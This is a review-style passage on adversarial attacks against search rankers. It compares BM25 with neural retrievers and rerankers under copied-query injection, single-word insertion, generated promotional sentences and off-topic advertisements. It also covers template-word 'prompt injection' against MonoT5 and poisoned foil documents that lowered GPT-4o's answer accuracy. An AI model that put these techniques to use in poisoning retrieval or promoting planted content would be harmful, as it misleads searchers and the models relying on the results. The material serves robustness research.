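
Both retrievers lost almost the same share of their nDCG, about 62% on SciFact and about 41% on NFCorpus. On SciFact, a planted document reached the top ten for every query under both methods.

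The neural model appeared easier to fool only in the exposure figures for NFCorpus, and that gap may not mean much. Sung and colleagues fixed BM25's vocabulary and word weights using the clean collection, so a query word that appears in no genuine document adds nothing to a planted document's score, whereas a live search engine would index the new word. NFCorpus queries are also very short, and under BM25 a genuine abstract that repeats a query word many times can outscore a planted document that contains it once. In a second set of runs, the documents planted for all the queries shared one collection, and BM25's exposure on NFCorpus was 97.2%. Adding competing documents cannot improve a document's rank unless the scores change, so the word statistics presumably differed between the two sets of runs, and the lower figure in the first set may partly reflect how BM25 was set up.

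Sung and colleagues also planted documents that contained only the query. BGE-small's exposure was 100% on both collections, which was almost inevitable because a document with the same text as the query has almost the same vector. Adding the unrelated instruction to the query made no difference on SciFact, where queries are long. On NFCorpus it weakened the attack considerably, raising nDCG from 0.137 to 0.205, while BM25's nDCG changed by only about 0.004. It seems that unrelated text can dilute a short query in a dual encoder's single vector, whereas BM25 still scores the query words and subtracts a little for length.

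In another control, which closely resembles the goldfish passage, the planted documents contained the query and a snippet of a genuine document that shared no words with the query. BM25's nDCG was the same as with the injected instruction on SciFact and differed by 0.0004 on NFCorpus, so a copied query next to ordinary off-topic text does fool BM25. The study also ran this control on latent semantic analysis (LSA), an older statistical method that compresses word counts into short vectors. On NFCorpus, exposure under LSA was 13.3 percentage points lower with the snippets than with the instructions, which again suggests that vector methods respond to the surrounding text.

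That control did not include BGE-small, so the most useful comparison is missing. Tamber reports neural results but no BM25 results for whole off-topic passages, while Sung and colleagues report BM25 results but no neural results for off-topic snippets. The two studies cannot simply be combined. On NFCorpus, Tamber found that BGE-large ranked only 6.8% of random passages with one added query in the top five, while BGE-small's exposure was 98.8%. The second figure allows five documents per query instead of one and counts any rank in the top ten. The models and the surrounding texts also differ. A random MS MARCO passage contains a lot of unrelated text for a two-word query to outweigh.

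This evidence gives no good support to the claim that query injection fools neural models more than BM25. A single copy of the query in a full-length passage may even fool BM25 more. Dual encoders rarely promoted such passages on the TREC queries, while BM25 scores a passage higher for the added words whatever the rest of it is about. Testing both methods on the same passages could settle this.

### Attackers who know only part of the query

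Sung and colleagues tested an attacker who had only two or four randomly chosen words of the query. They ran this test on a hybrid retriever that merges BM25 and LSA rankings, so the results do not cover neural models.

SciFact has 162 queries with at least eight content words. For these, a planted document containing two random query words, about 20% of the query on average, reached the top ten for 39.5% of queries. With four words, about 40% of the query, this rose to 89.5%. An attacker therefore does not need the exact wording of a long, specific query.

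More than half of the queries in NFCorpus contain at most two usable content words, so two words are often the whole query. Its figures look worse, at 84.8% with two words and 90.1% with four, but they are therefore weaker evidence about guessing.

One planted document containing the full query was enough to reach the hybrid retriever's top ten for every SciFact query and for 88.9% of NFCorpus queries. Planting five instead of one mainly displaced more genuine documents. On SciFact, nDCG fell from 0.465 without planted documents to 0.328 with one and 0.183 with five.

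### One added word

Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, add only a single word. They average the vectors of the query's words and choose the word whose vector is closest to that average. The chosen word summarises the query's meaning but may not appear in the query. When it doesn't, BM25 would normally not raise the passage's score for it, so the attack can exploit a weakness that BM25 lacks. The study did not test the attack on BM25 to confirm this.

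The targets were MonoT5-base and a cross-encoder built on the language model BERT. Both reranked the top 100 BM25 results for the same 97 TREC queries that Tamber used. Adding the word at the start of a document raised its rank in 44% to 57% of cases, depending on the model and the year of the queries. The average gain was between four and nine places.

A success here means any rise, even from place 60 to place 59. This is much easier than reaching first place, and the starting documents already matched the query well enough for BM25 to select them. Almost any edit will move some documents up and others down, so a success rate of around 50% is hard to interpret without knowing the rate for a random word. The average gain is stronger evidence because random movements in both directions would roughly cancel out.

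With access to the model's internals, Karmakar and colleagues tried the word in up to twenty places in the document and kept the one with the highest score. Success rose to between 87% and 91% for the BERT model, but much less for MonoT5-base, to between 59% and 65%. These results apply to a much better-informed attacker than one who adds a word at the top.

Documents ranked between about 40th and 80th were the easiest to move. Karmakar and colleagues suggest that documents near the top already have scores close to the maximum, while those near the bottom are too far from the query's subject for one word to help. Few users look at the 60th result, but moving a document from there can still matter in a pipeline that passes only part of the list to its next stage.

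### Plain queries and generated text

Much of the research on attacking neural rankers aims to produce text that looks more natural than a copied query. In *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models*, Chen, He and colleagues (2023) include a baseline that simply adds the query to the start of a document. They tested it on documents that MiniLM had ranked 51st to 100th or in the last five places among 1,000 BM25 candidates.

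The documents rose notably in the ranking but became less fluent. Chen and colleagues measured fluency with perplexity, which is higher when a text is harder for a language model to predict. Perplexity increased by about 8 points for the documents that started between 51st and 100th, and by about 17 for those at the bottom. In their own method, a language model writes a sentence that connects the query to the document. They say its main advantage is that it has a comparable effect on rank but damages fluency much less.

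*Topic-oriented Adversarial Attacks against Black-box Neural Ranking Models* (2023) also tested inserting query terms, this time to promote a document for a group of related queries. This worked better than the other baselines, which included PRADA, which replaces words with synonyms, and PAT, which adds a short optimised phrase. The paper's own method, based on reinforcement learning, outperformed all the baselines. The paper notes that anti-spam tools can detect inserted query terms, which gives attackers a reason to use the more complex method.

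More recent attacks use language models trained for the task. In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) present CRAFT, which adds a generated sentence of about twenty tokens to a document. They tested it on the same two groups of target documents as Chen and colleagues. The better version of CRAFT moved 44.5% of the documents ranked 51 to 100 into MiniLM's top ten, and 22.2% of those ranked in the bottom five. In the same experiment, the connecting-sentence method of Chen and colleagues moved 32.1% and 8.3%, and PRADA moved 1.2% and none.

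The added sentences also worked against other types of ranker. The same version of CRAFT moved 27.6% of the first group into the top ten of Qwen3-Embedding, a recent dual encoder, and 19.0% into the top ten of RankZephyr, a language model that orders a whole list. Among the bottom five, the rate was about 5% for both. The attack succeeded less often against RankZephyr than against MiniLM.

CRAFT's text is harder for a filter to detect than a copied query. The altered documents had an average perplexity of 42.5, slightly below the originals' 45.1. However, the experiment does not show how much of CRAFT's success depends on sophisticated writing. Bigdeli and colleagues required each training sentence to contain at least five terms related to the query, so the generated text may work partly by injecting keywords into fluent prose. Simply copying the query into the document might achieve a good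 part of the same gain in rank, but they did not test this among the six methods they compared with CRAFT.

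## Experiments that add off-topic text to relevant documents

Adding a sentence with no query words to a relevant passage always lowers its BM25 score. Neural rankers built on pretrained language models usually lower the score too, but the passage tends to drop fewer places in the ranking, and in a minority of cases its score rises. How often it rises depends on the added text and the passages used in the experiment.

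### Paired tests in ABNIRML

The ABNIRML measure comes from a set of tests in *ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020), which describes them as the first large-scale analysis of neural ranking models. Each test gives a model a query and two versions of a passage that differ in one respect. For added text, a pair counts as +1 if the model scores the altered version higher, −1 if it scores the original higher, and 0 if the difference is too small to matter. The measure is the average over all pairs. Parry and colleagues later reversed the sign, so a positive score in their work means the model more often scored the original higher.

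To decide which differences were too small to matter, MacAvaney and colleagues looked at the ten highest-scoring passages for each query in a development set and took the median gap between neighbouring scores. They did this separately for each model, because models score on different scales.

One test added a sentence to the end of passages from the TREC 2019 collection. The sentence came from a passage that human assessors had graded 0, the lowest grade. On the 2,501 pairs where the original passage was relevant, BM25 scored −0.18, meaning that on balance it ranked the originals higher. Three neural models on balance ranked the altered passages higher. MonoT5 scored +0.27, a BERT cross-encoder scored +0.13, and EPIC, which uses BERT to encode query and document separately, scored +0.34.

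Not every neural model behaved this way. KNRM and C-KNRM, two older neural rankers that compare word vectors without a pretrained language model, scored −0.12 and −0.08. A non-neural ranker that combines hand-made text features scored +0.15. The preference for added text was strongest in the models built on BERT and T5, the kinds of model that search systems later adopted.

A preference for long passages does not explain the result. When MacAvaney and colleagues compared passages of different lengths with the same relevance grade, EPIC and MonoT5 favoured the longer one only slightly (+0.05 and +0.06), and BERT showed no significant preference. MonoT5 also penalised additions that ought to help. When the researchers appended four short queries that a language model had generated from the passage, BM25 favoured the expanded versions of relevant passages (+0.34), but MonoT5 favoured the originals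 (−0.63). This may be because a string of queries reads badly, whereas an irrelevant sentence is still fluent. MonoT5 also strongly preferred passages in normal word order to shuffled ones.

Unlike the vodka advertisement, these sentences were still related to the query. Tamber points out that they came from passages that a search had returned for it, even though assessors had rejected those passages as answers. BM25's results support this, because it slightly preferred the altered version of passages that were not relevant to begin with (+0.06), and a BM25 score can only rise if the new text contains a query word.

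### Rank shifts by position

Parry and colleagues tested related and unrelated text separately. They took the top 100 BM25 results for each of the 43 TREC 2019 queries and added spans from three sources: passages relevant to the query, passages that assessors had judged for the query but graded 0 or 1, and passages judged for other queries. Only the last kind is off-topic injection in the sense used here. The table shows how many places a passage fell on average after they added such a span. Contriever is a dual encoder that represents each text as one vector.

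| Place of the unrelated text | BM25 | ColBERT | MonoT5 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the passage | 18.1 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 13.6 |
| Just before the most relevant sentence | 18.1 | 3.7 | 6.9 | 10.4 |
| Middle of the passage | 18.1 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 7.5 |
| Just after the most relevant sentence | 18.1 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| End of the passage | 18.1 | −0.3 | 1.9 | 4.9 |

Under all three neural models, documents dropped most in rank when the off-topic text was at the start and least when it was at the end, where it hardly changed ColBERT's ranking. Moving the text from the start to the end reduced the drop by about six places under ColBERT, seven under MonoT5 and nine under Contriever.

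The neural models did respond to what the added text was about. A passage rose 17 or 18 places under all three neural models when a span from a relevant passage was added at its start, compared with about five under BM25. Related but unhelpful text at the start raised it between seven and eight places under the neural models and about one under BM25.

This also explains an apparent conflict with MacAvaney and colleagues, who found that MonoT5 preferred passages with an added sentence by 0.43, taking relevant and irrelevant passages together. Parry and colleagues found an equally large preference for the altered passage when they added related text at the end. When they added unrelated text there, MonoT5 preferred the original by 0.30. The earlier finding that neural rankers reward useless text therefore seems to hold for text close to the query's subject, but they penalise unrelated text,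 though only lightly.

The averages in the table cover all 100 passages that BM25 returned for each query, many of which are not relevant. In the ABNIRML tests, MonoT5 favoured added text more on irrelevant passages (+0.51) than on relevant ones (+0.27). If the same holds here, a passage that answers the query would fall somewhat further than the averages suggest.

### Attention bleed-through

Parry and colleagues propose an explanation for the effect of position, which they call attention bleed-through. Transformers, the type of network behind all these models, use a mechanism called attention to build up a representation of each word from the words around it. On this hypothesis, a sentence that matches the query passes some of its apparent relevance on to the text that follows, so the model treats the following text as less irrelevant than it is. If $t_1$ is more relevant to the query $q$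 than $t_0$, the hypothesis predicts:

$$S(q,\,t_1\oplus t_0) > S(q,\,t_0\oplus t_1)$$

Here $S$ is the model's score and $\oplus$ joins two texts in the order shown. Both sides contain the same words, so BM25 would give them equal scores.

To test this, Parry and colleagues used a separate encoder to find the sentence in each passage closest to the query, and placed the unrelated text immediately before or after it. Placing the text after that sentence saved 3.7 places under ColBERT, 3.8 under MonoT5 and 4.7 under Contriever. Under MonoT5, the rank shifts also varied less from passage to passage when the text was near that sentence, so an attacker could better predict the result.

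However, text placed after the most relevant sentence is also later in the passage, and later text lowers the rank less anyway. Moving the added text from the start of the passage to the end makes the drop in rank smaller. Averaged over the three or four sentences of a typical passage, the difference is about two places per sentence under MonoT5. Moving the text past the most relevant sentence made nearly twice that difference, and the ratio is similar for the other two models. This gives the hypothesis some support. But the most relevant sentence may often be long, or come early in the passage, where each step makes more difference. For all three models, added text lowered the rank least at the end of the passage, rather than right after the most relevant sentence. The experiment measured scores and ranks, so it can't show whether attention causes the effect.

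### Advertisements written to fit the passage

Parry and colleagues then replaced the unrelated spans with advertisements. They used the five rejected Wikipedia sentences and had Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 write new ones. They prompted each model to promote the item in a sentence that used important keywords from the passage. For each neural model, the table gives the average fall first with the advertisement at the start, then with it at the end.

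| Advertisement | BM25 | ColBERT | MonoT5 | Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected Wikipedia sentence | 17.0 | 9.6 / 3.2 | 12.9 / 4.6 | 12.3 / 4.4 |
| Written by Llama 2 | 12.3 | 9.9 / 1.7 | 9.1 / 1.6 | 10.0 / 2.8 |
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 / 1.9 | 8.7 / 1.8 | 9.9 / 3.1 |

An advertisement written for the passage and placed at its end lowered the passage's rank by fewer than two places under ColBERT and MonoT5. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 did about as well as the much larger GPT-3.5, so the attack is cheap to run on many pages.

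The tailored wording also worked on BM25. It reduced the drop in rank by up to 6.5 places, more than under any neural model, presumably because the passage's keywords included some of the query's words. BM25 still penalised the advertisements most, because moving them to the end did not reduce the drop further.

The generated sentences were often poor advertising. For a passage about the price of a cheeseburger, Llama 2 wrote that "Honda motorcycles have 520 power-packed calories per serving". Tamber objects that such tailoring links the advertisement to the passage only superficially and dilutes the attacker's message. The dilution matters less to an attacker who only wants a brand name seen than to one spreading a specific claim.

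Parry and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet raise a passage's rank without knowledge of the query. It only reduces the drop in rank caused by adding off-topic text, so an attacker who uses it needs a passage that already ranks well.

### A later test on newer models

The neural models in that experiment date from 2020 to 2022. Tamber's 2025 experiments include newer encoders, but they measure success differently and leave out BM25, so they don't repeat the comparison. In the main test, Tamber added a random sentence from MS MARCO to the start of each model's top-scoring passage. The original passage stayed in the collection, so the altered version had to outscore it to rank first.

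The table gives top-1 and top-5 success with one and two added sentences. In the last column, the host is an answer of about 100 words that GPT-4o wrote for the query, with one random sentence at the start.

| Model | One sentence | Two sentences | Generated host, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 2.5% / 34.2% | 0.8% / 16.1% | 24.1% / 55.7% |
| BGE-large | 8.7% / 56.3% | 3.5% / 34.6% | 35.7% / 70.1% |
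| E5-sup | 9.9% / 66.4% | 3.1% / 39.2% | 38.8% / 72.6% |
| E5-unsup | 3.5% / 33.2% | 2.7% / 21.9% | 14.6% / 37.5% |
| Arctic-base | 8.9% / 56.1% | 2.5% / 32.2% | 36.1% / 68.9% |
| MiniLM | 0.4% / 62.5% | 0.2% / 42.9% | 41.0% / 76.7% |
| MonoT5-base | 0.4% / 57.3% | 0.4% / 34.8% | 35.5% / 74.4% |
| MonoT5-large | 0.0% / 42.1% | 0.0% / 29.1% | 25.2% / 64.9% |
| RankT5-base | 7.2% / 74.4% | 3.1% / 55.9% | 54.2% / 84.1% |

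With one off-topic sentence added at the start, between a third and three quarters of the altered passages stayed in the top five, but very few ranked above the clean original. Adding a second sentence lowered the top-five share for every model, by between 11 and 27 percentage points. This drop is at least in the direction that the length axiom requires.

Neither size nor extra training protected the models consistently. BGE-large kept more altered passages in the top five than BGE-base, while MonoT5-large kept fewer than MonoT5-base. E5-sup was much more tolerant of off-topic text than E5-unsup, despite its further training on search data. Tamber suggests that noise in such training data may teach a model to overlook irrelevant sentences. This is plausible because web passages that answer a question often contain a line or two about something else, and a model learns to rank them highly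 anyway.

#### Generated passages

Top-1 success was far higher with the generated passages than with the MS MARCO passages, but the comparison is uneven. The attacker adds only one document, so the generated passage had no clean copy to compete with. This probably explains most of MiniLM's rise from 0.4% to 41.0%. Top-5 success is the fairer comparison, and it rose by 4 to 23 percentage points.

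Tamber suggests that generated text might do better because it is coherent and complete, and because the added sentence makes up a smaller share of a longer passage. Length can't be the full explanation, because even generated passages of about 50 words, shorter than the average MS MARCO passage, had higher top-5 success under most of the models. It may also be that GPT-4o's answers match the queries better and would have ranked higher anyway. Separating these explanations would require the ranks of the generated passages without the added sentence.

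#### Hateful sentences

Tamber also compared potentially hateful sentences from ToxiGen, a data set of machine-written hate speech, with random sentences that had the same spread of lengths. For all nine models, top-5 success was 1 to 9 percentage points higher with the hateful sentences. BGE-large, for example, kept 79.4% of passages in the top five when the added sentence was hateful and 70.1% when it was random.

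The rankers did not appear to penalise hate speech more than other unrelated text. This is unsurprising, since learning to estimate relevance does not teach them to penalise abuse. The small advantage of hateful sentences is harder to explain. A random sentence from a web page often names a particular product, place or person, which may pull the passage further from the query than a general statement about a group of people does. Tamber did not test this explanation.

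### Comparing neural models with BM25

The 18 places lost under BM25 and the two lost under MonoT5 are not directly comparable, because a rank shift also depends on how close the other passages' scores are. Parry and colleagues used BM25's top 100 out of nearly nine million passages, so the BM25 scores of those passages are likely to be close together. A neural model's scores for the same 100 passages may be more spread out, because it can score some of them as off-topic.

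In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2024) added a single word that was not in the query to passages among BM25's top 1,000. The passages fell by about 22 places on average. In the earlier example of a 58-word passage containing each query word twice, one extra word lowers the BM25 score by only about half a percent. A tiny change in score can therefore move a passage 22 places when many passages have similar scores, so BM25's large rank shifts do not show that it penalizes unrelated text heavily.

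Crowding could have the opposite effect for MonoT5. Parry and colleagues note that its scores for relevant passages lie close together, so a small change in score could move one of these passages far in the ranking.

The preference score avoids this problem because it records only which version a model scores higher. With unrelated text added at the end, the preference scores in favor of the original were 0.97 for BM25, 0.36 for Contriever, 0.30 for MonoT5 and 0.09 for ColBERT. If ties are rare, the altered passage scored higher in between 1% and 2% of cases for BM25, about 35% for MonoT5 and about 45% for ColBERT. This is good evidence of a real difference, though BM25's figure follows almost automatically from its length correction, and many of the resulting score reductions would not change the order of the first few results. MacAvaney and colleagues ignored small differences and found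 that BM25's preference score for the original was only 0.18 on relevant passages, although some of their added sentences probably contained query words.

A passage that still answers the query may also deserve to keep its rank. If only four passages in the collection answer the query, the altered one should stay above all those that don't, and a ranker that leaves it in fourth place is working correctly. BM25 could push it below passages that contain the query's words but don't answer it. For the searcher, that can be the worse mistake, unless the added text is harmful. Top-5 success alone therefore doesn't prove that a model ranked the passage wrongly.

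An altered passage that outranks its own clean original is much stronger evidence, because adding an unrelated sentence cannot make a passage a better answer. BM25 cannot rank the altered passage higher unless the added sentence contains query words. In Tamber's experiment, the altered passage outranked the original in up to 9.9% of cases with the sentence at the start and up to 23.1% with it at the end.

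Tamber's figures may understate how often the models make this mistake on ordinary relevant passages. Tamber altered each model's top-scoring passage, whose wording already suits that model best, so almost any change is likely to lower its score. This may partly explain why MonoT5-base almost never preferred the altered version when Tamber put the sentence at the start, but did so in about 17% of cases when Parry and colleagues altered passages from throughout the ranking.

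These experiments give good support to one specific form of the claim that off-topic text misleads neural rankers more than BM25. Neural rankers sometimes score a passage higher when unrelated text is added to it, and BM25 almost never does. The evidence comes mainly from short web passages and modest-sized encoders. Neither Parry and colleagues nor Tamber tested a dual encoder built on a large language model, such as Qwen3-Embedding.

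### Words from the ranking prompt

Some words unrelated to the query or the passage raise the passage's rank under neural models when added to it. MonoT5's input follows a fixed template with the labels "Query:", "Document:" and "Relevant:", and the model then predicts "true" or "false". Parry, Fröbe and colleagues tested whether an attacker could exploit this by adding words from the template to the passage. They call this prompt injection, although the added words contain no instruction. They reranked the top 1,000 BM25 results for the TREC queries of 2019 and 2020, and repeated each word or phrase up to five times.

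Repeating the label "relevant:" five times at the start of passages raised them by an average of 64 places under MonoT5-base on the 2019 queries and 51 on the 2020 queries. More than three quarters of the passages rose. These additions never helped under BM25, where passages fell by 22 or 23 places for one extra word and by 41 to 43 for two.

Repeating "true", the most obvious word to add, lowered passages by about nine places on average under MonoT5-base, although in one example it raised MonoT5's probability of relevance for a passage about fleas from 0.11 to 0.46. "Relevant: false" worked better than "relevant: true", so the model was evidently not just continuing a verdict that the attacker had started. "Information:", which is not part of the template, was almost as effective as "relevant:", raising passages by 57 places on the 2019 queries. The form of a label followed by a colon may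 matter more than its meaning.

Models without such a template were also affected, but by different words. With Electra, a BERT-type cross-encoder, adding five copies of "pertinent" to the end of passages raised them by about 30 places on the 2019 queries. The largest version of MonoT5, with 3 billion parameters, resisted "relevant:" but not "important", which raised passages by 42 places. An attacker who doesn't know which model a search engine uses would therefore have to guess which word to add.

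These gains are averages over 1,000 candidates, and passages that already ranked high moved much less. To estimate the damage to search results, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues simulated a worst case in which every irrelevant passage received the addition that raised it most. On the 2019 queries, this reduced MonoT5's nDCG@10 from 0.70 to 0.67. BM25's nDCG@10 stayed at 0.48 because none of the additions could raise a passage's score.

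## How position and length change the effect of added text

Unlike BM25, most neural models score a passage differently depending on where the added words appear, and the best position for an attacker depends on what they add. A copied query usually works best at the start of an unrelated passage. Adding an off-topic sentence to a relevant passage usually lowers its rank least when the sentence goes at the end.

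### Start, middle and end

Tamber tested all three positions with the TREC queries. Text added in the middle went between two neighbouring words chosen at random, so it usually split a sentence. The table gives top-5 success after adding one copy of the query to a random passage, and after adding one off-topic sentence to the model's top-scoring passage.

| Model | Query at start / middle / end | Off-topic sentence at start / middle / end |
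|---|---|---|
| BGE-base | 1.6% / 0.2% / 1.2% | 34.2% / 48.9% / 59.6% |
| BGE-large | 1.4% / 0.8% / 0.8% | 56.3% / 68.9% / 76.3% |
| E5-sup | 0.0% / 1.2% / 0.2% | 66.4% / 73.6% / 83.7% |
| E5-unsup | 18.4% / 3.3% / 37.3% | 33.2% / 59.4% / 53.8% |
| Arctic-base | 4.3% / 1.0% / 0.6% | 56.1% / 77.7% / 83.9% |
| MiniLM | 36.9% / 21.2% / 15.1% | 62.5% / 84.1% / 92.6% |
| MonoT5-base | 26.6% / 15.3% / 3.7% | 57.3% / 84.7% / 96.9% |
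| MonoT5-large | 25.6% / 14.6% / 1.9% | 42.1% / 77.1% / 88.0% |
| RankT5-base | 8.5% / 17.9% / 12.6% | 74.4% / 85.4% / 97.3% |

The pattern is clearest in the rerankers MiniLM and MonoT5. Most of the dual encoders promoted so few random passages that the effect of the query's position is hard to see. BGE-large's 1.4% and 0.8%, for example, are about seven and four passages out of 485. On scrambled passages, which are easier to promote, BGE-large ranked 18.6% in the top five when the query was at the start and 6.2% when it was at the end.

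Both halves of the pattern follow if a model gives more weight to early text. Suppose a dual encoder made its vector by averaging three equal parts of a passage, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the earlier toy example, where medicine and fish-keeping are at right angles, a goldfish passage would have a similarity to the query of 0.71 with the query as its first part, but only 0.24 with the query as its last. A list of symptoms with a vodka advertisement would have a higher similarity with the advertisement last (0.97) than with it first (0.71). Real encoders mix the parts together before they produce a vector, so this example only illustrates the direction of the effect.

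The clearest exception is E5-unsup, which ranked 22.1% of random passages first when the query was at the end and 6.8% when it was at the start. The 22.1% rate was the highest of any model tested with a single copy of the query in a random passage. On scrambled passages the effect reversed, with top-5 success of 43.1% at the start and 9.7% at the end, so a general bias toward late text can't explain the result. RankT5-base is a milder exception, for which the query worked best in the middle of a random passage.

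Position also matters when there is no query. In *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents, or removed text from them, and compared each new vector with the original. Changes at the start reduced the similarity by up to 12.3% more than changes at the end. An off-topic sentence therefore shifts a document's vector less at the end than at the start.

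### Paired tests of position, length and wording

A paired test compares a model's scores for two documents that differ in one property. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) built such pairs from Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia texts in which annotators marked facts as relations between two named things. For example, one fact is that the Italian town Leonessa is twinned with Gonesse in France. A template turns this fact into the query "What is the sister city of Leonessa?", and the evidence sentence is the one that names both towns.

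The researchers made 250 pairs of documents for each of these four tests. Both documents in a pair contain the answer, and the "neutral" sentences mention neither the subject of the query nor the answer.

| Property | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| Early position | evidence sentence, then neutral sentences | neutral sentences, then evidence sentence |
| Short length | evidence sentence alone | evidence sentence and the neutral rest of the document |
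| Literal match | subject named exactly as in the query | subject under a longer version of its name |
| Repetition | evidence and two sentences that name the subject | evidence and two neutral sentences |

The dense retrievers on average scored the first document higher in every test. They included Contriever, with and without fine-tuning on MS MARCO, and Dragon+, one of the two strongest on ordinary search questions. To compare the tests, Fayyaz and colleagues used the paired t-statistic:

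$$t=\frac{\bar{d}}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average difference in score, $s$ is the standard deviation of the differences and $n$ is the number of pairs. With 250 pairs, a $t$ beyond about 1.97 in either direction is unlikely to arise by chance. Dragon+ had a $t$ of about 16.6 for literal match, so the average difference was slightly larger than one standard deviation.

By this measure, short length, literal match and early position had the strongest effects, and repetition had a weaker effect. But $t$ measures how consistently a model scores one document above the other, not how many places the other would lose in a ranking. Even a tiny difference in score gives a high $t$ if it hardly varies from pair to pair.

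Fayyaz and colleagues did not run BM25 on the pairs, but its formula includes all of these preferences except the one for early position. The tests therefore show that dense retrievers share much of BM25's bias toward surface features, but not that they are easier to fool than BM25.

#### Length

Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for short documents to representing each document as a single vector, in which unrelated text dilutes the evidence. One copy of a query added by an attacker should therefore raise the score of a short off-topic passage more than that of a long one, and an added advertisement should lower a relevant passage's score less when the passage is long.

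Tamber's generated answers were about 50, 100 or 200 words long, so they allow a rough check of the effect on relevant passages. A 20-word off-topic sentence at the start would make up 29% of the shortest text and 9% of the longest. As the answers grew from 50 to 200 words, top-5 success rose from 55.9% to 75.1% for Arctic-base and from 81.9% to 90.1% for RankT5-base. But it fell from 67.8% to 63.9% for E5-sup and barely changed for MonoT5-base. GPT-4o wrote a different answer at each length, so match quality may have changed along with the dilution.

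#### Several preferences combined

The most striking result comes from a test in which the preferences favored a document without the answer. This document, the foil, repeated the subject's name twice and added a sentence about it that did not answer the query. The other document had the evidence sentence in the middle, with the same four unrelated sentences before and after it. For a query about the publisher of the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the foil repeated the title and said that the game had received mixed reviews. The other document named the publisher, but the rest of it was about a town in Nigeria.

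Every model chose the document with the answer in fewer than 10% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. The rate was 0.4% for Contriever, 1.2% for Dragon+ and 7.6% for ColBERT. ReasonIR-8B, a much larger retriever, had the highest rate at 8.0%.

Fayyaz and colleagues then changed the foil by adding a sentence with a wrong answer. Five of the six retrievers they tested scored this poisoned version higher in every pair, and the sixth did so in 98.8% of pairs. GPT-4o answered less accurately with the poisoned document than with no document.

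The foil resembles keyword injection, but unlike the goldfish passage, it is on the right subject. Its competitor is also unusually weak, since a web page that names a game's publisher is normally about the game, or at least about games. BM25 would almost certainly rank the foil higher too, because it is shorter and contains the title more often. The test shows that these retrievers do not reliably favor passages that contain the answer, but it does not estimate how often a foil would beat the pages in a real collection.

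#### From pairs to real searches

Before designing the tests, Fayyaz and colleagues examined 60 cases in which retrieval had failed. They identified a long document as a problem in 33 and position in only two. The sample is small and the analysis preliminary, but it shows that a preference can be very consistent in controlled pairs and still account for few of the errors that users see.

A lower score changes a document's rank only if another document's score lies between the two scores, and a paired test has no other documents. Its texts are also unnatural, because a sentence moved from the middle of an article to the start may refer to things the reader has not met yet. Some of the score difference may come from such breaks, although many pages that an attacker has altered contain them too.

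The pairs also don't simulate an attacker. The queries all use fixed wording to ask for one fact about a named thing, and the neutral sentences in most tests come from the same article as the evidence, so they are much closer to the subject than a vodka advertisement would be. A real attacker can try several placements and keep whichever ranks best, which would make the attack stronger than an average over fixed placements suggests. But the attacker may be unable to edit the best place on someone else's page.

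### Answer position in unaltered documents

*Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) leaves the documents unedited and groups questions by where the answer appears. For one of its two test sets, GPT-4o mini wrote questions about the beginning, middle or end of web passages of 500 to 1,024 words. The table gives nDCG@10 on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Type | Beginning | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
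| BM25 | word matching | 89.6 | 89.6 | 88.8 |
| BGE-M3 | dual encoder | 88.6 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | dual encoder | 86.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | dual encoder | 87.4 | 88.4 | 88.1 |
| ColBERTv2 | one vector per token | 88.7 | 77.8 | 64.3 |
| BGE-reranker-v2-M3 | cross-encoder | 95.2 | 95.2 | 94.7 |

BM25 and the reranker were almost unaffected by position, but ColBERTv2 and most of the dual encoders did worse when the answer came later. The test used fewer questions for ColBERTv2 and the reranker, so the figures are best compared along each row.

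In natural documents, questions about the end may be easier or harder than questions about the beginning. BM25 ignores position, so its scores help check for this difference. On the other test set, built from short Wikipedia passages, BM25 scored 76.6 for answers in the first 100 characters and 79.5 for answers after the first 500, while the score of OpenAI's model fell from 85.2 to 71.1. Harder questions therefore probably don't explain the model's decline.

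The steady reranker scores seem to contradict Tamber, whose rerankers were very sensitive to position. The two experiments used different rerankers, and MonoT5 may weight early text more heavily than newer models do. The experiments also measured different things. A reranker can give a document a lower score because its answer comes late and still rank it first if no other document contains the answer. Tamber's altered passages competed with their originals and with other good answers, so a small drop in score could lower them several places. Testing the newer rerankers on Tamber's passages would show which explanation is right.

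For many dual encoders, position matters more in longer documents. In *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ten dual encoders in ten languages, comparing only documents of similar length to separate the effect of position from that of length. Their Position Sensitivity Index (PSI) is one minus the ratio of the worst score to the best across twenty positions. If the worst position scores 60 and the best scores 80, the PSI is 0.25.

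The average PSI rose from 0.18 for documents of up to 512 tokens to 0.41 for those near 2,048. Some of the 0.18 may be noise, because the lowest of twenty scores is always somewhat below the highest. The PSI for the longest documents also differed widely between models, at 0.62 for GTE-multilingual-base and 0.18 for inf-retriever-v1. NV-Embed-v2, which had looked steady in *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, favoured the end of documents here and had a PSI of 0.81 for the longest ones. An attacker who assumed that early text always counts most would put the added text in the wrong place for this model.

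### Proposed causes

#### Training data

A model may learn to prefer early text because the answers in its training data tend to come early. News articles often put the main point first, and relevant text in MS MARCO is concentrated near the start of documents. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) tested this with eight language models, fine-tuning four copies of each on about 41,000 examples. The copies differed only in whether the answers in their training data appeared at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or equally often in all three.

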